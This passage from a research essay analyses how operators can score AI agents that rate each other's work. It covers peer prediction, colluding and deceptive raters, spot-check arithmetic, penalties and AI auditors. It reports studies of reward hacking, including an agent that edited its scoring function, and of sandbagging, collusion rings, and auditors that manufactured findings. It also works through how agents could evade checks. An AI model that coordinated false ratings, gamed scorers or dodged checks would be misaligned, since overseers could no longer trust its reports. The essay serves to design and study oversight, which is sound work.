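With the largest expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, so an operator choosing between answers would have done better to reverse the scores. Peer prediction's best result, 0.19, was also below the largest judge's 0.24.

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome are low even when the score perfectly separates the two outcomes. This can explain only part of the problem, because normally distributed scores that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80 with correctness, and the effect cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

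Their account of weak experts doesn't explain the negative value either. If the source's answer adds little to a strong expert's prediction, the scores should shrink towards zero but not reverse. Perhaps a strong expert already expects the right answer, so seeing it adds nothing, while a wrong answer is evidence that the target may have made the same mistake. In that case, shared errors would raise the score.

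The scores track accuracy better when averaged over many questions. Across subjects, models' average scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.50. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' priors differ less in the sciences. An operator might therefore trust such scores for a set of proofs, but hardly for a set of policy reports. Even in mathematics, a good average is weak evidence about any one proof.

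### Deceivers in the majority

The theorems cover cases where one participant lies at a time. Qiu and colleagues ran an initial test with more than one liar, using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and varying the number of deceptive copies from one to three. With Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model as the only expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When at least half the group was deceptive, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants.

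A majority can be expected to earn some reward even for false answers, because a false answer helps predict other false answers. But with two participants on each side, neither has a majority. The deceptive answers may have been easier to predict from each other, or they may have been more helpful to this expert.

An expert with 360 million parameters did better. Honest participants still scored higher than deceivers when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. The researchers also examined how each participant's score would have changed if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others kept their answers. On average, honesty scored higher in every mix. That is encouraging as an incentive to be honest, but an operator who ranks agents by their actual scores could still put the deceivers first.

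All the deceivers in this test followed a prompt to give a false but convincing answer. They didn't exchange messages, agree on a lie or try to raise their scores. The test shows how the score responds to a block of false answers, but not whether agents would form such a block or how much they could raise their scores by planning one.

Deceivers would probably benefit from agreeing on their lies in advance. If a question has one right answer and three equally tempting wrong ones, two deceivers that choose separately will give the same wrong answer a third of the time. If they agree on a lie first, they will match every time, so each one's answer will predict the other's much better. Copies of a model with the same prompt may already match more than a third of the time, in which case planning would help less.

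Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had become misleading through training on human feedback, without being prompted to deceive. Weaker experts were again better at detecting the deception. This kind of deception is more realistic than the prompted kind, but it still involves no coordination.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's method to train a model not to give in to users' opinions. They treated a group of the model's own responses to each true-or-false question as the raters. They prove that if the whole group agrees in advance on one symmetric rule for answering, the group can't raise the part of its score that rewards surprisingly common answers. The proof doesn't cover collusion among only some of the raters.

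Training changed all the responses together, so the model could in principle have learned a shared way to game the scoring. Instead, it changed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the test used factual questions and gave the model no reason to do anyone a favour.

### Scoring written reviews

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores reviews, so it is closer to the problem of agents that rate each other. Its method rewards a review by how well it helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. A reviewer could earn some reward by repeating the abstract, so a second version rewards only what the review adds to a synopsis. Before scoring, another model rewrites the reviews in a common style.

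When Lu and colleagues replaced human reviews from the ICLR conference with reviews by GPT-4, the average score fell, and it fell further with GPT-3.5. The second version penalised the models' reviews more.

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called GEM, which uses the same difference of log probabilities as Qiu's score. They compared GEM scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews. The correlation was 0.43, or 0.48 when the measure excluded information already in the abstract, compared with 0.54 for marks GPT-4o gave directly.

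GPT-4o's marks were easier to inflate, though. They rose when the researchers added the same meaningless sentences to every review. They rose much more, by 0.7 standard deviations, when a model wrote the review from the abstract alone, whereas GEM penalised such reviews. It is useful to catch reviewers who haven't read the work, because impartial selection rules give them no reason to read it. But Xu and colleagues warn that GEM may wrongly give a model the highest score if every reviewer submits text written by that model, as happens in groups of agents that all run on one model.

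Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the probabilities with a model's yes-or-no judgement of whether two responses concern the same source. Their measure, TVD-MI, is the share of same-source pairs the model accepts minus the share of mismatched pairs it accepts. If it says yes to 80% of same-source pairs and 10% of mismatched ones, the result is 0.70. Like Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, this subtracts the agreement that would occur on unrelated work.

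The study tested about 30 prompted ways of writing in each of ten domains, some faithful and others lazy or misleading. For translation and summarisation, TVD-MI usually distinguished a pair of faithful responses from a pair with one bad response, scoring 0.70 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For conference reviews, it scored only 0.54.

When Robertson and Koyejo disguised summaries with odd capital letters, padding or inserted patterns, TVD-MI stayed above 0.70, while LLM judges fell to between 0.46 and 0.67. They didn't test responses that add as many shared details as possible, useful or not, which they expect could raise the measured overlap. Two colluding reviewers could easily do this by agreeing on which details of a report to mention.

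### Thirty attempts to raise a score

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these measures on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers. It also adds a measure that splits the reference text into single claims and asks a model whether the text under test supports each one. The measure then subtracts the text's support for claims taken from an unrelated text.

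The manipulations included rewording a text, padding it, and making it more positive or more extreme. The degradations removed information, for example by deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict. The last column shows the correlation with human grades on two sets of student reviews.

| Measure | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 | Degradations it failed to penalise, of 37 | Correlation with human grades |
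|---|---|---|---|
| Four LLM judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.46 and 0.48 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 | 0.29 and 0.04 |
| Claim by claim | 0 | 3 | 0.20 and 0.47 |

The judges agreed most closely with people but were also the easiest to manipulate. Model quality doesn't explain why they were so easy to manipulate, because 20 of the 30 manipulations worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 when it was a judge, but none worked when it answered the questions used for the information measures.

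TVD-MI's perfect record is partly due to insensitivity. On two of the three sets of reviews, it failed to penalise reviews with a reversed verdict. This makes sense because two reviews can clearly be about the same paper even if one recommends acceptance and the other rejection. It is a serious gap for detecting inflated ratings, since the verdict is what a generous reviewer changes. The claim-by-claim measure did penalise reversed verdicts.

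Passing a manipulation test means only that the altered review didn't score significantly higher. It may not have scored lower, so a reviewer with an outside reason to be generous could still inflate a review without losing anything. The tests also altered one review at a time and left the reference unchanged, so they don't show what happens when two reviewers inflate together. Xu and colleagues used fixed manipulations and recommend that future tests include an adversary that searches for new ones.

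### Paying judges for their verdicts

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reward ratings directly in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. One model answers questions, and three judges from different model families label each answer correct or incorrect. The operator divides the questions into two batches and, for each pair of judges, tabulates their labels for each batch in a two-by-two table. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants. Each determinant is the number of answers both judges labeled correct times the number both labeled incorrect, minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement.

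For example, suppose each batch has four answers, and two judges agree that two are correct and two are not. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, and the payment is 16. If both judges always say "correct", each determinant is 4 × 0 − 0 = 0, and they earn nothing. They also earn 16 if they swap every label, or if half of the answers in each batch are long and they label by length.

After the judges adjusted to these rewards, their majority vote was right on 87.0% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broader test, it was right on 70.7%, compared with 60.0%. On GPQA, a much harder test, it was right on 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

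Most of the gain came from the weaker judges. On ARC-Challenge, one rose from 57% to 86%, while the strongest rose only from 83% to 85%, and all three ended within about a point of each other. The weaker judges may have learned largely to agree with the strongest, which is useful when the strongest is right but makes their later agreement less informative. The guarantee assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct answer. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by running the judges separately, but separate models often make the same mistakes.

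None of these judges had anything to gain from the success of the model it judged, so the experiment didn't test whether rewards for honesty work on judges that do. A reward of 16 for honesty might not be enough if dishonesty earned the judge a favour worth 20.

### Raters that can make promises

In two recent experiments, agents can talk before rating each other's work. In *PROVE* (2026), two agents running on the same model exchange five rounds of messages, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work. Both see the resulting rewards and write private notes for later rounds, which give them the memory they need to reciprocate. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) uses a similar game, but its rules allow agents to base a verdict only on the partner's complete log. It checks the messages for mutual promises to accept each other's work and for agreements on a common rule for accepting.

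Such promises are very different from four copies separately following a prompt to deceive, because they concern verdicts, both sides gain from them, and the agents know whom they are helping. An experimenter could test peer prediction in this setting by adding a third rater, rewarding all three for how well their verdicts predict each other, and comparing runs with and without the private messages. The experimenter would need to know the quality of the work being rated, and should vary the reward for having one's own work accepted from nothing to more than the reward for honest rating. The acceptance reward at which verdicts begin to inflate would show how strong an incentive to trade favours peer prediction can withstand.

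## Spot checks against verified work

Peer prediction rewards raters for predicting each other's ratings, so they can earn the highest reward even when they are all wrong. A spot check compares a random sample of ratings with ground truth and penalizes raters that inflated. Agreeing with each other doesn't help raters pass, but someone has to verify the quality of the sampled work.

### How many ratings to check

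Suppose an inflated rating gains the rater *g* points. The operator checks each rating with probability *p*, a check exposes an inflated rating with probability *d*, and a rater that fails a check loses *F* points. An inflating rater then loses *pdF* on average, so honesty pays if

*pdF* ≥ *g*

With *g* = 1, *d* = 0.8 and *F* = 20, the operator has to check at least 1 / (0.8 × 20) = 6.25% of ratings, or one in 16. Doubling the fine halves this minimum.

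In the example of agents A and B, *pdF* was the average fine. An agent that inflated alone saved 1 point of work, so checking 6.25% of reviews would deter it. But if both inflated, each gained 4 points, and deterring them would require checking 25% of reviews.

Rings are harder to deter because one member's false review can help all the others while only that member risks the fine. If each of *k* members gains *g* from the review, the condition for deterrence becomes *pdF* ≥ *kg*.

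| Agents that share the gain | Checks needed, *F* = 20 | Checks needed, *F* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| 16 | 100% | 20% |
| 20 | Impossible | 25% |

The same applies to marking rivals down in the conferences simulated by Li and colleagues, where a dishonest review carried a 1% risk of an audit and a two-round ban. If 100 authors each submit three papers per round and the conference accepts 27%, a banned author loses about 1.6 accepted papers, so the average penalty for a dishonest review is 0.016 papers. A false low mark that frees a place is worth 0.01 papers to an author acting alone and 0.02 to a ring of two. The audit therefore deters authors acting alone but not rings of two or more.

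If the operator could fine every member of the ring, *k* would cancel out. But that requires evidence of who belongs to it.

### Fines that hit honest raters

If a check wrongly finds inflation in an honest rating with probability *f*, honest raters lose *pfF* on average, and the condition becomes

*p*(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *g*

With *f* = 5%, the operator has to check only slightly more ratings (6.7% instead of 6.25%), but most of the fines may be undeserved. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Those were reports on the agents' own work, so 2% is only a rough guide to how often they would inflate ratings. If 200 of 10,000 ratings were inflated, checking 6.7% of them all would lead to about 11 deserved fines and 33 undeserved ones.

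A rater can avoid undeserved fines for inflation by giving lower marks than it thinks the work deserves. The operator therefore has to fine raters for marks that are too low as well, or the checks will replace an upward bias with a downward one.

### Why peer prediction can require more checks

An operator with a few expert verdicts could pay raters for agreeing with the expert on checked work and pay them a fixed sum for unchecked work. The operator could also combine the checks with peer prediction, replacing the fixed sum with payment for agreeing with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that the combination often needs more checks than the fixed-sum scheme, even though it uses more information.

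The earlier example of rating by length shows why. Honest pairs earned 0.195 points per report, and pairs that rated by length earned 0.50. Suppose that reading a report takes 0.05 points of effort, and that an honest rater agrees with an expert as often as with another honest rater.

- Under the simple scheme, reading raises a rater's pay by 0.195 when there is a check and by nothing otherwise. It is worth the effort if 0.195*p* ≥ 0.05, which means checking 26% of reports.
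- Under the combined scheme, honest raters earn 0.195 − 0.05 = 0.145 after effort. If they all rate by length, they earn 0.50 on unchecked reports and nothing on checked ones. Honesty pays better only if 0.145 ≥ 0.50(1 − *p*), which means checking 71%.

The theorem covers any peer-prediction method in which raters can settle on an uninformative equilibrium that rewards them more than honesty does when there are no spot checks and effort is free. Combining such a method with spot checks takes at least as many checks as the simple scheme. Gao and colleagues show that the theorem applies to every method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed, if raters share a signal they can observe without effort, such as length. Peer prediction has to make honesty more rewarding than the whole group's best shortcut, while the simple scheme only has to make honesty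 the better choice for each rater individually.

The comparison sets a demanding standard by requiring the combined scheme to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. An operator who accepted honesty as one of several equilibria might need no checks at all. Accepting this would be risky with copies of one model, because they can easily settle on the same shortcut.

Another design arranges the raters in a tree. Experts check only the top layer, and each layer's reports are used to check the layer below. Honesty is then the only equilibrium if the top layer faces enough checks and every rater knows which layer it is in. With AI raters, though, a blind spot in the top layer could pass down the whole tree.

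### Choosing which ratings to check

The operator might save work by making the chance of a check depend on the mark, since some marks are more suspicious than others. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, calculate the best checking rates for students who mark work as good or bad and earn a reward only if a check confirms their mark.

In one example, 80% of the work is good, graders are right 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of the effort. If the expert checks all marks at the same rate, that rate has to be 50%. If the rate can depend on the mark, the expert needs to check only 10% of the "good" marks and 29% of the "bad" ones. When three students grade each piece of work, the expert has to look at 18% of the work. With ten students, this rises to 23%, because a "bad" mark from any of them can trigger a check.

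Checking "good" marks less often makes it less profitable for a lazy student to always write "good", the likelier answer. A rater that gains from inflation calls for the opposite policy, since only "good" marks can be inflated and need checking. Agents that review each other may be both lazy and generous, so the savings in this example probably wouldn't carry over in full.

### Students' marks and experts' checks

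*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob, Abdolhosseini and Leyton-Brown, 2021) describes a peer-grading system that starts all students in a supervised pool, where a teaching assistant regrades everything and only the assistant's mark counts. Students leave the pool by grading accurately, partly on essays with known marks, and return to it if a later check finds poor grading. In a course with 117 students, about 40% had left the pool by the first assignment and about 80% by the second, and the share stayed near that level afterward.

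Expert checks still took a lot of work, as assistants did 460 reviews for 1,203 submissions. The system can also reward students for agreeing with the consensus, but that option is off by default because of the result by Gao and colleagues. Students can appeal against their marks, which tends to discourage graders from giving low ones. Students have little reason to appeal against marks that are too high, so appeals alone would push marks up.

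Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference*, studied four years of a similar course. Each year, assistants checked between 474 and 644 essays, mostly those with suspiciously high marks, disagreement between graders, or graders with a poor record. Choosing essays this way probably caught more bad grading than random checks would have. But the checked essays weren't representative, so the researchers couldn't use them to measure how accurate the marks were overall. An operator who wants to measure inflation should keep some of the checks random.

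The accuracy figures come from simulated classes in which assistants graded a quarter of the submissions. On a scale from 0 to 5, combining four students' marks gave an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for a single assistant. The simulated students made independent errors, but copies of one model would not. The method was also slow to identify students who didn't read the essays and gave marks near the class average. After one week, its estimates of students' effort correlated with their actual effort at only 0.3, rising to 0.7 later in the course.

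### Who does the checking

A careful expert can judge almost any kind of work, but experts are slow and make mistakes. METR's investigators, for example, missed basic errors in their agents' analysis.

Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof, and they run quickly. The hard part is stating what to prove. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how a security firm prepared to review the Miden virtual machine, which runs other programs and proves it ran them correctly. Over six months, the firm's AI agents built tools for the review, including a formal model of the machine. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs that cover a large part of Miden's core library, and the tools exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal funds. A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, and the 100 agents at Google DeepMind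 showed what happens when a grader doesn't check that a proof matches the original statement.

Tests take less effort to write than proofs, but agents can more easily pass them without doing the work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that scoring functions have to measure what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the models they score.

Other models can read nearly anything, so NIST's AI evaluation centre, CAISI, uses them to search transcripts for cheating. A model with no stake in the result, like Anthropic's arbiter, has less incentive than a peer to rate work generously, but it may still miss the same flaws.

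Hall and Thompson's test of five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, gives an idea of what *d* and *f* might be for such checkers. With *f* at 5%, the best auditors' *d* was close to 1 for reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 0.8 for sandbagging (hiding one's abilities). In one case of reward hacking, an agent had edited the function that scored it so that every answer passed, and every auditor caught this. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs.

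OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. An auditor that catches 80% of logs with misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of clean logs would produce that ratio if 4% of the logs contained misbehaviour.

So many false alarms rule out automatic fines, but the auditor could still work well as a filter. Suppose it reads all 10,000 ratings in the earlier example, 200 of them inflated, and a person reads only those it flags. It flags 160 inflated ratings and 490 honest ones, so the person reads 650. Random checks at 6.25% would take about as much reading but include only 12 or 13 inflated ratings. If the person confirms 80% of the inflated ratings they see, a fine of 1.6 points is enough to deter inflation, compared with 20 under the random checks. The false alarms take up the person's time, but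 few honest raters have to pay a fine. The operator would still need some random checks to find the kinds of inflation the auditor misses.

This calculation assumes that auditors detect inflated ratings as well as they detect sandbagging, and the sandbagging in the test was unusually easy to see. METR (2025) compiled the labelled logs. To produce the sandbagging examples, it instructed a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to underperform, then edited the instructions out of the model's recorded reasoning. METR notes that these examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging leaves no trace in a transcript. In METR's own tests, auditors needed to see the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but not to detect reward hacking, which shows up in the code. An inflated review can look just like an honest one, so detecting it is probably more like detecting sandbagging than detecting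 reward hacking.

Checkers need incentives too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them. Rewarding it for correctly identifying planted behaviours also failed, because it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared pairs of investigations, but false alarms stayed low only when the training included models with nothing to find. Anyone who rewards agents for finding inflated ratings should include plenty of honest ratings among those they check, and penalise false accusations.

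### What an agent can lose

A penalty has to affect something that influences the behaviour of the agent or its owner, and it isn't obvious what an agent loses when an operator deducts 20 points.

A deposit is the simplest case. The owner loses money if the agent's ratings fail a check, and can respond by changing the agent's instructions or using a better model. But *F* can't exceed the deposit, so a deposit of 20 could not deter the ring of 20 in the table, even if the operator checked every rating.

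An agent that loses its reputation loses whatever it would have earned from it. If a good record brings in 2 extra points per job and the agent is likely to get ten more jobs, it loses 20 points. With only one job left, the loss is 2 points. Where new identities are easy to create, the agent's owner can also abandon the bad record and start again.

An operator can give an unreliable rater less work, or supervise it as Mechanical TA 2 supervises students. This protects people from bad ratings even if the agent doesn't care about future work. But it achieves nothing if the replacement is another copy of the same model. And if the penalty is as severe as deletion, an AI checker may protect the rater.

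Developers can also use failed checks as a training signal to make the model less likely to inflate ratings. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that a person can't pay more than they own, but a developer who writes the training objective can make the penalty as large as it likes. In theory, a penalty of 1,250 would allow the operator to check only one rating in 1,000.

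Training may not work that way, because a model learns from the penalties it actually receives. If it inflates 20 of 1,000 ratings and the operator checks 6.25%, it receives about one penalty on average. At 0.1%, it would usually receive none and learn nothing. Frequent small penalties are likely to work better in training than rare large ones, even when the average penalty is the same. Training also rewards any form of inflation the checks miss.

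A deployed agent doesn't learn from a fine unless its developer retrains it, but it may respond to a warning. Announced penalties reduced collusion in the pricing experiments, although nobody has shown the same for ratings.

Large penalties also fail under some conditions. Gans and Holden show that rare checks deter every kind of agent only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out in advance whether it will be checked, and the penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

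The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent can pay *l* points to learn whether the operator will check its next rating, and then inflates only when there will be no check. It gains (1 − *p*)*g* − *l* on average, so honesty pays only if

*p* ≥ 1 − *l*/*g*

The fine doesn't appear in this condition, so with *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.1, the operator would have to check 90% of ratings however large the fine was. The operator can avoid this problem by choosing the sample after all the ratings have been submitted.

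The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to lose only their credit for the task if they were caught, and they would also get no credit if they stopped. So for a task they couldn't solve honestly, cheating was never worse than giving up. A reviewer that can't judge a report is in a similar position if it gets no credit for saying so. Partial credit for an honest "I can't tell" lowers *g*, and the operator can pass the reports that get this answer to a person.

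### Work that nobody can verify in time

No penalty works when a check can't distinguish an inflated rating from an honest one. Suppose experts disagree so much about research proposals that a check flags 10% of inflated ratings and 8% of honest ones. Even if the operator checks every rating, a fine of 20 makes inflaters lose only (0.10 − 0.08) × 20 = 0.4 points more on average than honest raters, less than the gain of 1 from inflating. A much larger fine could outweigh that gain, but honest raters would pay nearly half of the fines if both kinds of rating were equally common, and most of them if inflation were rare.

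Sometimes the truth comes out too late. A forecast for the next decade, a plan for a new business or an assessment of whether a model is safe to release may take years to prove right or wrong. If a penalty arrives after *T* rounds and the agent discounts each round by δ, the condition becomes

*pd*δ^*T* *F* ≥ *g*

With δ = 0.9, *d* = 0.8 and *F* = 20, the operator can't deter inflation if the verdict takes 30 rounds, because even checking everything imposes an average discounted penalty of only 0.68 points. By the time the verdict arrives, the agent may no longer be in use, and people will have acted on the rating.

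An operator can often check parts of such work. A safety assessment might cite 200 test results, and a person could rerun ten of them and penalize any reviewer that had approved a false one. This gives reviewers a reason to check the results, but not to give an honest opinion on whether those results show that the model is safe.
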